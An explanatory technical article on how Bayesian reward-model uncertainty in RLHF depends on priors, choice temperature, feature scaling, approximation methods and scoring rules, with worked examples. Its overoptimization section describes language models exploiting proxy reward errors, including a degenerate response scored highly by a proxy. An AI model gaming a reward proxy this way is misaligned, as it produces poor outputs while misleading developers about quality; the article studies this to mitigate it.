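# How sensitive Bayesian reward uncertainty is to modeling assumptions

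## Reward models that report their own uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model, trained on human judgments, that gives each of an AI system's responses a numerical score. Developers use the scores as a stand-in for human approval when they train language models, because asking people about every response would cost too much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then adjust the language model until its responses earn higher scores.

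Most reward models return only a score for each response, but some also estimate how far off that score might be. Bayesian methods derive this estimate from a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the observed judgments. Engineers use it to steer a system away from responses that the reward model cannot score reliably, and to choose which comparisons people should label next. Both uses assume that the estimate reflects how well the comparisons determine the reward. The estimate also depends on several choices that the modelers made before seeing any comparisons, and nobody can tell from the estimate alone how much of it comes from those choices and how much from the comparisons.

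### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer themselves, so the usual training data are pairwise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and got a typical answer in three to five seconds. To turn such answers into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that remains the standard choice for language models. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

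$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently that minimize the average loss over the $n$ comparisons, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other:

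$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

To build a reward model for a language model, engineers often replace the output layer of a pretrained network with one that returns a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If the new layer is linear, the reward is $r = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features the network computes for the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) and $\eta$ holds one weight per feature. Fitting $\eta$ with the network held fixed is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between feature vectors.

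Only differences in reward enter the formula. Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level, however many are collected. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it; here the differences are identifiable and the level is not. This is harmless for a single score but can distort an uncertainty estimate, because two models that agree on every comparison may still give the same response very different scores, and a careless calculation would count that difference as uncertainty about the response. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of several kinds of uncertain reward model, adds a term to the loss that pulls scores toward zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled each of their reward models to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

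The logistic curve assumes that people's error rate falls toward zero as the difference in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues did not expect this of their contractors, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of preferring the better option at 95%, however large the difference.

### Overoptimization

A reward model fitted to a finite set of comparisons makes mistakes, and a system trained to score highly on it will tend to find them. Overoptimization means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, so true quality was known by construction. They then trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices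 and optimized against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell.

One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the strength of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the original model; for best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

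$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked that it held up to 60,000.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of such a response. Asked for a company that gives back to its community, an overoptimized language model produced a string of phrases about ensuring "quality and quality and quality". The proxy reward model scored the response 7.1, and the gold reward model scored it −0.9.

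More comparisons move the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. They derived the law from a simplified model with independent Gaussian rewards, and it closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter. Buying more data is therefore an expensive way to move the peak, which is part of the appeal of a reward model that can report its own uncertainty.

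An uncertainty estimate can help only if it is larger for responses on which the reward model errs more. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. Selecting for a high proxy score then yields less true reward than the score indicates, but the expected true reward still rises with the score, so the fall in true reward that they observed requires errors of some other kind. If the noise were the same size everywhere, an uncertainty penalty would also be the same for every response and would not change their ranking.

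### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A reward with one unknown parameter is enough to show how Bayesian inference produces such an estimate. Suppose responses differ only in whether they cite a source. A response that cites a source has reward $\theta$, and one that does not has reward 0.

The prior is the probability distribution over reward functions, here over $\theta$, that the modeler assumes before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the prior precision. A larger $\lambda$ concentrates the prior more tightly around zero. With $\lambda = 1$, about 95% of the prior probability lies between −2 and 2, so the modeler assumes that raters very probably choose the sourced response between 12% and 88% of the time.

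The likelihood is the assumed probability of the observed judgments given a reward function. If raters chose the sourced response in $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives $\sigma(\theta)^k\,(1-\sigma(\theta))^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to obtain the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ after the update:

$$p(\theta \mid k, n) \;\propto\; \sigma(\theta)^k\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta)\big)^{n-k}\, e^{-\lambda\theta^2/2}.$$

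The table shows how the posterior for $\lambda = 1$ changes as comparisons are added, with raters choosing the sourced response 80% of the time. The width is the standard deviation of a Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak, and the last column gives the share of the posterior precision (one over the squared width) that comes from the prior.

| Comparisons | Peak of the posterior | Standard deviation | Share of precision from the prior |
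|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 33% |
| 100 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 6% |

Without a prior, the best estimate would be 1.39 in both of the lower rows. The choice of prior hardly matters at 100 comparisons, but at ten it supplies a third of the reported precision. A language model's reward has thousands of weights or more, and the comparisons provide a lot of information about some of them and almost none about others. If a feature takes the same value in both responses of every pair, it cancels out of every difference. Under a prior that treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that feature's weight then stays identical to its prior, however many comparisons are made.

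### Ignorance and disagreement

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with a vocabulary question. Somebody who knows no Swahili may give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, just as they would for a coin, but a dictionary would settle the word's meaning, while no amount of study would settle the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could remove. In preference data, the remaining uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from raters' mistakes and from real differences between their judgments.

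The two can hide behind the same prediction. Before any comparison, the one-parameter model above predicts that raters will choose the sourced response half the time. After a thousand comparisons that split evenly it makes the same prediction, now with good reason. The variance of the next label $Y$ (1 if the rater chooses the sourced response, 0 otherwise) separates the cases:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\sigma(\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta))]}_{\text{noise and disagreement}}.$$

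The total variance is 0.25 both times. The epistemic term is about 0.04 at the start and close to zero after the thousand comparisons. Even with no data, the model attributes more than four fifths of the variance to the raters, purely because of the prior and the logistic curve.

The standard model also doesn't represent differences between raters' preferences. If 70% of raters always prefer the sourced response and 30% always prefer the other, the fitted $\theta$ is the same as if every rater chose the sourced response 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* states the underlying convention that one fixed reward function generates all the labels and any remaining variation comes from the random draw of each label. Under this convention, any uncertainty about the reward itself counts as epistemic.

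Hüllermeier and Waegeman further divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Approximation uncertainty is about which model in the chosen family is best, and it shrinks with more data. Model uncertainty is about whether the family contains a good model at all. A posterior over the parameters of one family measures only approximation uncertainty.

### Ensembles, Laplace approximations and dropout

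No one can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so engineers use substitutes. One substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained with different random choices. The members' average is the score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on its own random resample of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues, working with language models, varied the starting weights and the order of the data. To save computation, many groups share one frozen language model among the members and train only a small separate head for each. Members agree where the comparisons determine the reward, and elsewhere their differences depend on how each one was initialized. To preserve diversity, *RewardUQ* penalizes each head for moving away from its random starting weights, which is mathematically equivalent to giving each head a Gaussian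 prior centered on those weights. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of the variance at about 71% for five members.

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered at the posterior's peak, as in the table above, and uses the curvature there to set the width. If the peak is sharp, small changes in the weights would fit the data and prior much worse, so the Gaussian is narrow. Applying the method to a linear output layer with a Gaussian prior on its weights gives a Bayesian linear head, whose uncertainty takes little extra computation per response. Yang and colleagues applied the method deeper in the network. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model through LoRA, which freezes the original weights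 and trains small additional matrices, and computed the curvature with respect to those matrices. They then treated the network as linear near the peak to convert uncertainty in the weights into an error bar on the score, leaving the score itself unchanged.

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from overfitting by switching off each unit at random, with a fixed probability, during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proved that this training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related probabilistic model. They leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network many times, and use the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The method takes little extra computation, but critics doubt that the spread reflects the evidence. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating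 the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, although a true posterior would narrow if each copy counted as a fresh observation. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) similarly objects that the shape of the supposed posterior depends on an arbitrary number, the probability that a unit stays active.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a hidden random variable and infers its distribution from a few demonstrations given in the model's input.

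### Earlier work on distributions over rewards

The idea of a posterior over rewards predates language-model training. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent wants from what it does, and in 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that behavior is rarely explained by only one set of rewards. In their example, an expert keeps taking an action that may lead to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of them would explain the choice. They therefore put a prior on the reward of every state and assumed that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*$ is the expected total future reward after the action if all later choices are optimal, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's skill. With two options, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula.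 They suggested a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for problems where most states carry little reward, and a two-peaked Beta prior for problems where a few goal states carry a lot.

To choose actions, however, Ramachandran and Amir needed only the average of the posterior. They proved that the best policy for the average reward function also minimizes the expected loss over the whole posterior, so the posterior's width does not affect the choice of policy.

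*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a cautious way to act on reward uncertainty. It treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence about what the engineer wants, given the environments the engineer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target over dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behavior in the training environment, so the written reward carries no information about lava. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples, which leads it around the lava.

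The lava weight varies across the samples only because the prior allows it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that gives weight to something close to the true reward, and that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. They also faced the problem of absolute level again, because a worst-case rule's decisions depend on the choice of zero point. They therefore had to fix a reference, such as the robot's starting position or its typical behavior in training.

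### Conservatism and exploration

Conservative methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty. With $s(x,y)$ as the standard deviation of the reward, Yang and colleagues replace the score by the pessimistic score

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,s(x,y),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty; they also test a version with the variance in place of the standard deviation. Take a response with score 3 and standard deviation 2, and a plainer one with score 2 and standard deviation 0.2. At $k = 1$ the pessimistic scores are 1 and 1.8, and the plainer response wins. Had a tighter prior halved the first response's standard deviation, its pessimistic score would be 2 and it would win instead, on the same comparisons.

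Exploration turns the preference around and seeks uncertainty out, because a label is worth most where it could change the model. Christiano and colleagues sent raters the pairs on which their ensemble disagreed most. If a fraction $p$ of the members (or of the samples from a posterior) favors the first response, the priority of the pair, in the form given by *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), is

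$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest when the votes split evenly. Counting votes ignores margins. Members that all place a pair within a hair of a tie may split evenly too, although they agree in substance and one more label would teach them little. An alternative in the same paper, expected information gain, ranks pairs by how much the answer would be expected to narrow the distribution over reward functions, and gives such a pair low priority.

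### Assumptions behind the reported number

Besides the comparisons, a reported reward uncertainty depends on five assumptions:

- The prior fixes the spread wherever the comparisons are silent, and part of it wherever they are few.
- The choice model, usually Bradley–Terry, fixes how much each answer counts as evidence about the reward.
- The assumed population of raters, usually one reward function shared by everybody, decides whether a split vote counts as noise or as a conflict between groups.
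- The features limit the differences between responses that the reward can depend on, and a posterior over their weights contains no doubt about a feature that is missing.
- The approximation, whether ensemble, Laplace or dropout, replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with one that somebody can.

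## How the prior and the assumed shape of the posterior change a pessimistic score

In a linear reward head, the prior and the choice model both affect the reported uncertainty through a single matrix. A short calculation with two features shows that assumptions the comparisons cannot test may determine which of two responses gets the higher pessimistic score.

### The variance of a linear reward head

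Write $d_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)$ for the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison $i$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the recorded choice probability $\sigma(\eta^\top d_i)$. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and precision $\lambda$ on every weight, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$J(\eta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma(\eta^\top d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\eta\rVert^2 .$$

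The inverse covariance in the Laplace approximation is the second derivative of $J$ at its minimum $\hat\eta$. The second derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so

$$H = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = \sigma(\eta^\top d_i)\big(1-\sigma(\eta^\top d_i)\big).$$

A response with features $\phi$ then has estimated reward $\hat\eta^\top\phi$ and variance $s^2 = \phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$.

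Now take a direction $u$ in which no comparison varies, so that $u^\top d_i = 0$ for every $i$. Multiplying gives $Hu = \lambda u$, hence $H^{-1}u = u/\lambda$, and the variance along a unit vector $u$ is exactly $1/\lambda$. Any feature vector splits into a part $\phi_\parallel$ that the comparisons cover and a part $\phi_\perp$ at right angles to all of them, and the variance splits in the same way:

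$$s^2 = \phi_\parallel^\top H^{-1}\phi_\parallel + \frac{\lVert\phi_\perp\rVert^2}{\lambda}.$$

The last term contains no data, and it is rarely negligible. A head on LLaMA 7B has 4,096 weights, and 1,000 comparisons cover at most 1,000 directions, so the prior alone determines the uncertainty in at least 3,096 directions. Larger data sets cover more directions, but the responses may differ so little in some directions that $\lambda$ still outweighs the data.

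Some implementations change the first term too. *RewardUQ* drops the factors $w_i$ because they depend on the current weights, so the sum would have to be recomputed after every update. Since $w_i$ never exceeds 1/4, dropping it counts each comparison as at least four times as informative as the choice model implies. This shrinks the reported uncertainty only where there are data.

### Two responses and one data set

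Suppose the head has two features. In each of 100 comparisons the responses differ by one unit in feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. Hold the fitted weight of feature 1 at 1; the weight of feature 2 stays at its prior mean, 0. Each comparison has $w = \sigma(1)(1-\sigma(1)) = 0.197$, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 19.7 + \lambda & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda \end{pmatrix}.$$

Response A has features (1, 0), an estimated reward of 1, and a variance of $1/(19.7+\lambda)$. Response B has features (2, 1), an estimated reward of 2, and a variance of $4/(19.7+\lambda) + 1/\lambda$. The table gives each response's pessimistic score, which is its estimated reward minus one standard deviation. In the last row, the choice model changes instead of the prior, as explained below.

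| Prior precision | Inverse temperature | A: mean and s.d. | B: mean and s.d. | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00, 0.22 | 2.00, 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.91 | B |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00, 0.22 | 2.00, 3.19 | 0.78 | −1.19 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50, 0.11 | 1.00, 1.02 | 0.39 | −0.02 | A |

Lowering the prior precision $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 barely changes the score of A, which relies on the feature that raters have judged 100 times. B's score falls by 2.1 points, so the choice switches from B to A. These scores hold the weight at 1 so that only the width changes, but refitting the weight makes little difference. If raters favored the response with more of feature 1 in 74 of the 100 comparisons, the fitted weight is 0.99 at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.04 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and the choice still switches from B to A.

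The flip occurs at $\lambda \approx 0.77$, well before a tenfold change in precision, and corresponds to raising the prior standard deviation of a weight from 1 to 1.14. No comparison in the data set helps determine which value suits feature 2. Power-scaling checks test fitted models for this kind of sensitivity.

The zero point of the reward scale matters here, as it does for a worst-case rule. A modeler can subtract a reference response's features from every feature vector without changing the likelihood. With A as the reference and $\lambda = 1$, A scores 0 with no uncertainty, while B has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.02, so it scores −0.02 and loses. With B as the reference, B scores 0, A scores −2.02, and B wins. Pessimism favors the reference response because the modeler treats its reward as known, so a pessimistic score needs a stated reference as much as a stated prior.

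### The assumed temperature of choice

The standard formula fixes how consistently raters follow their own rewards. A more general version is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y) - r(y')]\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A larger $\beta$ means that raters choose the better response more reliably for a given difference in reward. Most reward models set $\beta = 1$ without comment, and for a model that returns only scores this is a harmless choice of units.

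Doubling $\beta$ is no longer harmless once there is a prior. The likelihood depends only on the product $\beta\eta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves the fitted weight of feature 1 to 0.5. The curvature is multiplied by $\beta^2 = 4$, so the data now contribute 78.6 to the precision of that weight, and its standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.11. The standard deviation of the second weight remains 1, because the prior alone sets it. B falls to −0.02 in the last row of the table because everything the data determine has halved and the prior's contribution has not.

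Substituting $\eta' = \beta\eta$ makes the relation between inverse temperature and prior precision exact. A prior of precision $\lambda$ on $\eta$ is a prior of precision $\lambda/\beta^2$ on $\eta'$, so doubling the inverse temperature at $\lambda = 1$ gives the same ranking of responses as setting $\lambda = 0.25$ at the original temperature. A modeler who assumes more reliable raters therefore also assumes a weaker prior, perhaps without noticing. A wrong temperature can change the order of the pessimistic scores, even though in theorems on reward inference it can be treated as benign because it preserves the order of the estimated rewards.

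One remedy is to infer the temperature as well. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, gives the temperature $\tau = 1/\beta$ a prior in which $\log\tau$ is normally distributed with mean $\log 2$ and standard deviation 1. This puts about 95% of the prior probability between 0.28 and 14. The method can learn $\tau$ from comparisons because it requires the reward weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which fixes the scale of the reward. Without such a constraint, comparisons determine only the ratio $\eta/\tau$, so a prior on the temperature acts as another prior on the reward scale.

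### Choosing the prior precision from data

One can choose $\lambda$ with held-out data instead of guessing it. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) centers a Gaussian prior on the pretrained weights and adjusts the variance to make the validation labels as probable as possible. In the two-feature example, this procedure could not set the prior variance for feature 2 if the held-out comparisons resemble the training set. Feature 2 would cancel out of those comparisons too, so the labels would be equally probable whatever the prior on its weight.

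Empirical Bayes avoids the held-out set by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. In the Laplace approximation, the part that depends on $\lambda$ is

$$-\tfrac12\log\lvert C + \lambda I\rvert + \tfrac{D}{2}\log\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\eta\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is the data's contribution to $H$ and $D$ the number of weights. Directions without data cancel out of the first two terms. In the example the maximum is at $\lambda \approx 0.95$, a value that comes entirely from the fitted weight of feature 1. B wins at that value, but on the premise that the weight of a feature nobody compared is probably about as large as the weight of one that people did. The premise may be reasonable, but it comes from the decision to use one $\lambda$ for both features.

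The scale of the features matters just as much. If the network returned feature 2 multiplied by 3.2, B's error bar would grow about as much as it does when the precision falls tenfold. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that empirical Bayes does not remove this dependence. In a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction the same. The paper's smallest example is the function $c\max(0, ax)$ with Gaussian noise. If the squared inputs sum to 100 times the noise variance, the paper's formula selects a precision of 0.50 for $a = c = 1$ and 0.24 for $a = 2$, $c = 1/2$, although the two functions are identical.

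The effect is large in trained networks. Pal and Rai made 20 such rescaled copies of one image classifier, and the selected precisions differed by a factor of up to 4.14. The probability that the copies assigned to the same class for the same image differed by up to 0.26. When the approximation covered only the last layer, as in a linear reward head, the average confidence of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 0.81 with the original weights to 0.56 across ten rescaled copies. Their correction removes the variation by converting each copy to a standard form before applying the prior. However, many standard forms are possible, and each amounts to a different prior. Pal and Rai again select among them by marginal likelihood.

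In *RewardUQ*, the tuned value of $\lambda$ for the Bayesian linear head ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 depending on the base model. In a direction without data, these values give standard deviations of about 32 and 3.2 respectively, before applying the multiplier that sets the width of the reported interval. The paper's formulas also average the training loss over the comparisons but sum over them in $H$, so the same $\lambda$ implies a different prior in each. With about 62,000 comparisons, $\lambda = 0.01$ in the averaged loss corresponds to a precision of 620 on the summed scale, while the covariance formula uses 0.01.

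*Laplace Redux* (2021), a guide to the Laplace approximation for neural networks, explicitly allows the approximation's prior variance to differ from the one implied by the weight decay used in training, provided the approximation is applied as a separate step after training. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model with no weight decay, so the prior in their covariance formula affects the error bar but not the score. Choosing the prior separately improves the uncertainty estimate without changing the trained model, but the result is no longer the posterior of any one model.

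Proposals for tuning the prior where data are missing rely on examples from outside the training distribution. *Laplace Redux* describes a criterion that rewards accurate predictions on validation data and high uncertainty on a chosen set of outliers. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) explains why these two goals conflict. It proves that raising the prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, up to a limit, but too large a variance also makes the model underconfident on familiar inputs. Using outliers makes the assumption explicit, but somebody still has to decide which responses count as outliers and how unsure the model should be about them.

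### Unanimous comparisons

In the example, raters disagreed often enough to fix the size of the first weight. If they never disagree, even that size depends on the prior. Return to the model with one parameter $\theta$, the reward for citing a source, and suppose raters choose the sourced response in all $n$ comparisons. The likelihood $\sigma(\theta)^n$ keeps rising as $\theta$ grows, so without a prior there is no best finite value. With a Gaussian prior the peak satisfies

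$$n\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta)\big) = \lambda\theta.$$

For 100 comparisons, the peak is at 3.4 when $\lambda = 1$, at 5.2 when $\lambda = 0.1$, and at 7.2 when $\lambda = 0.01$. The peak depends only on the ratio $n/\lambda$, so collecting ten times as many unanimous answers moves it as far as weakening the prior tenfold. As the prior weakens, the standard deviation at the peak grows from 0.49 to 1.3 to 3.5. The comparisons establish that the sourced response is better and make small values of $\theta$ implausible, but they set no upper limit on $\theta$.

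Statisticians call comparisons separable when some weight vector ranks every pair as the raters did. Multiplying that vector by a constant above 1 makes all the recorded choices more probable, and the same problem arises. Comparisons are easily separable when the reward head has thousands of features. In a LLaMA 7B head, the feature differences $d_i$ can be linearly independent for up to 4,096 comparisons. When they are, some weight vector gives $\eta^\top d_i = 1$ for every pair, even if the raters answered by tossing coins.

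The shape of the prior then matters as well as its width. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, compares two priors that satisfy a published list of desired properties. The Gaussian prior amounts to adding a squared penalty on the rewards, while the beta-separable prior has the same effect on the posterior's peak as adding fictitious comparisons to the data. In the one-parameter example, one fictitious win and one fictitious loss would put the peak at $\log 101 = 4.6$, against 3.4 for the Gaussian with $\lambda = 1$. The review cites an observation that the two priors look much alike when plotted on the scale of rewards. That similarity is of little help when the data are unanimous, because the peak then depends on the priors' tails.

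### Random initialization as a prior

An ensemble's random starting weights act as its prior, even though nobody writes one down. Suppose we train several linear heads on the two-feature data, starting from weights with standard deviation 1. No comparison produces a gradient for the second weight, so without regularization each head keeps its starting value, and the ensemble's disagreement about feature 2 is the spread of the initialization. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all the weights toward zero, eventually brings the second weight to zero in every head, so the ensemble shows no disagreement about feature 2 even though it has no data on it.

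*Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same dilemma in deep networks, where regularization makes the members less diverse but removing it lets them overfit. The paper calls an untrained network a "quasi-prior" because training can move the weights so far that no trace of their starting distribution remains. It proposes pulling each member toward its own random draw, called an anchor.

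A calculation in one direction shows how close this comes to a posterior. Let the data favor the value $m$ with curvature $c$, and draw the anchor $a_k$ of member $k$ from the prior, with variance $1/\lambda$. The member minimizes $\tfrac{c}{2}(\theta-m)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-a_k)^2$, which gives

$$\theta_k = \frac{cm + \lambda a_k}{c+\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta_k) = \frac{1}{c+\lambda}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{c+\lambda}.$$

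The factor $1/(c+\lambda)$ is the exact posterior variance, and $\lambda/(c+\lambda)$ is the prior's share of the precision. Where there are no data, $c = 0$ and the ensemble reproduces the prior exactly. For feature 1 at $\lambda = 1$, the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.05, while the posterior's is 0.22. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) prove both results for Gaussian models with any number of parameters in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. Spread that comes only from random anchors is therefore accurate where the prior determines the answer but too small where the data determine it.

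Adding suitable noise to the labels, or resampling the data, supplies the missing variance $c/(c+\lambda)^2$. In linear regression, the total variance is then exact. Pearce and colleagues caution that the correction is not exact for neural networks or classification, and a model of pairwise choices is a classifier. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution could also correct the variance, but the required width depends on the curvature of the likelihood, which is unknown in advance for most models.

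In directions without data, any nonzero pull toward the starting weights leaves the final spread equal to the starting spread. Engineers usually choose the starting distribution to make training stable, and it need not match anyone's beliefs about rewards. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, however, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) interpret it as a prior. Their reward model is an ensemble of ten small networks on top of a frozen language model, and they treat each network's initial reward function as a sample from that prior. They then tuned the prior for performance, trying pull strengths from 0.1 to 1,000 and output scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. They chose the best output scale separately for each exploration method, so the prior, which is supposed to represent beliefs held before any queries, depended partly on how the queries were chosen.

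The strength of the pull toward the anchors matters where data are sparse but not absent. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) found that anchored ensembles performed poorly at the strength theory prescribes and needed tuning. If the tuned strength no longer matches the spread of the anchors, the correspondence with a Gaussian prior no longer holds.

Randomized prior functions make the prior a separate part of the model. Each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one, and the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different where the data do not constrain them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses such an ensemble of up to 100 members in a reward model of about nine billion parameters. The choice of random network is another assumption. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which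 estimates long-run returns in reinforcement learning, compared two kinds of random network on a synthetic regression task, and one gave better-calibrated uncertainty than the standard multilayer network.

### From a distribution to a single score

Training needs one number per response, so a rule must reduce the distribution of rewards to a score. The common rules use the ensemble's mean, use its minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the argument for the minimum, which is that it prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula.

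They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution $p$ of a response's reward with a worse one, $Q$, at a price proportional to the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \inf_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, p)\big\}.$$

A small $b$ makes distortion cheap. To solve the problem, define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/b}/Z$ with $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/b}]$. Writing out the divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ shows that the expression in braces equals $b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,Q^*) - b\log Z$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions coincide, so the adversary's best choice is $Q^*$ and

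$$\tilde r = -b\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2b} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6b^2} - \cdots$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ is its third central moment, which measures skew. As $b$ grows, the score approaches $\mu$. As $b$ approaches zero, $Q^*$ concentrates on the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is its minimum. If $p$ is Gaussian, the series stops after the variance term, giving the variance penalty with coefficient $1/(2b)$.

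The truncation can be badly wrong when the posterior is not Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of ten in which eight members rate a suspect response highly and two flag it. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| $b$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance over $2b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
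| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At $b = 1$ the Gaussian formula gives too high a score because it ignores the skew toward low scores. At $b = 0.25$ it gives −4.49, although no member scored the response below −2. A system using it would rank this response below one that all ten members score at −3, even though every member scores that other response lower. Subtracting standard deviations has the same defect once the coefficient exceeds about 1.9.

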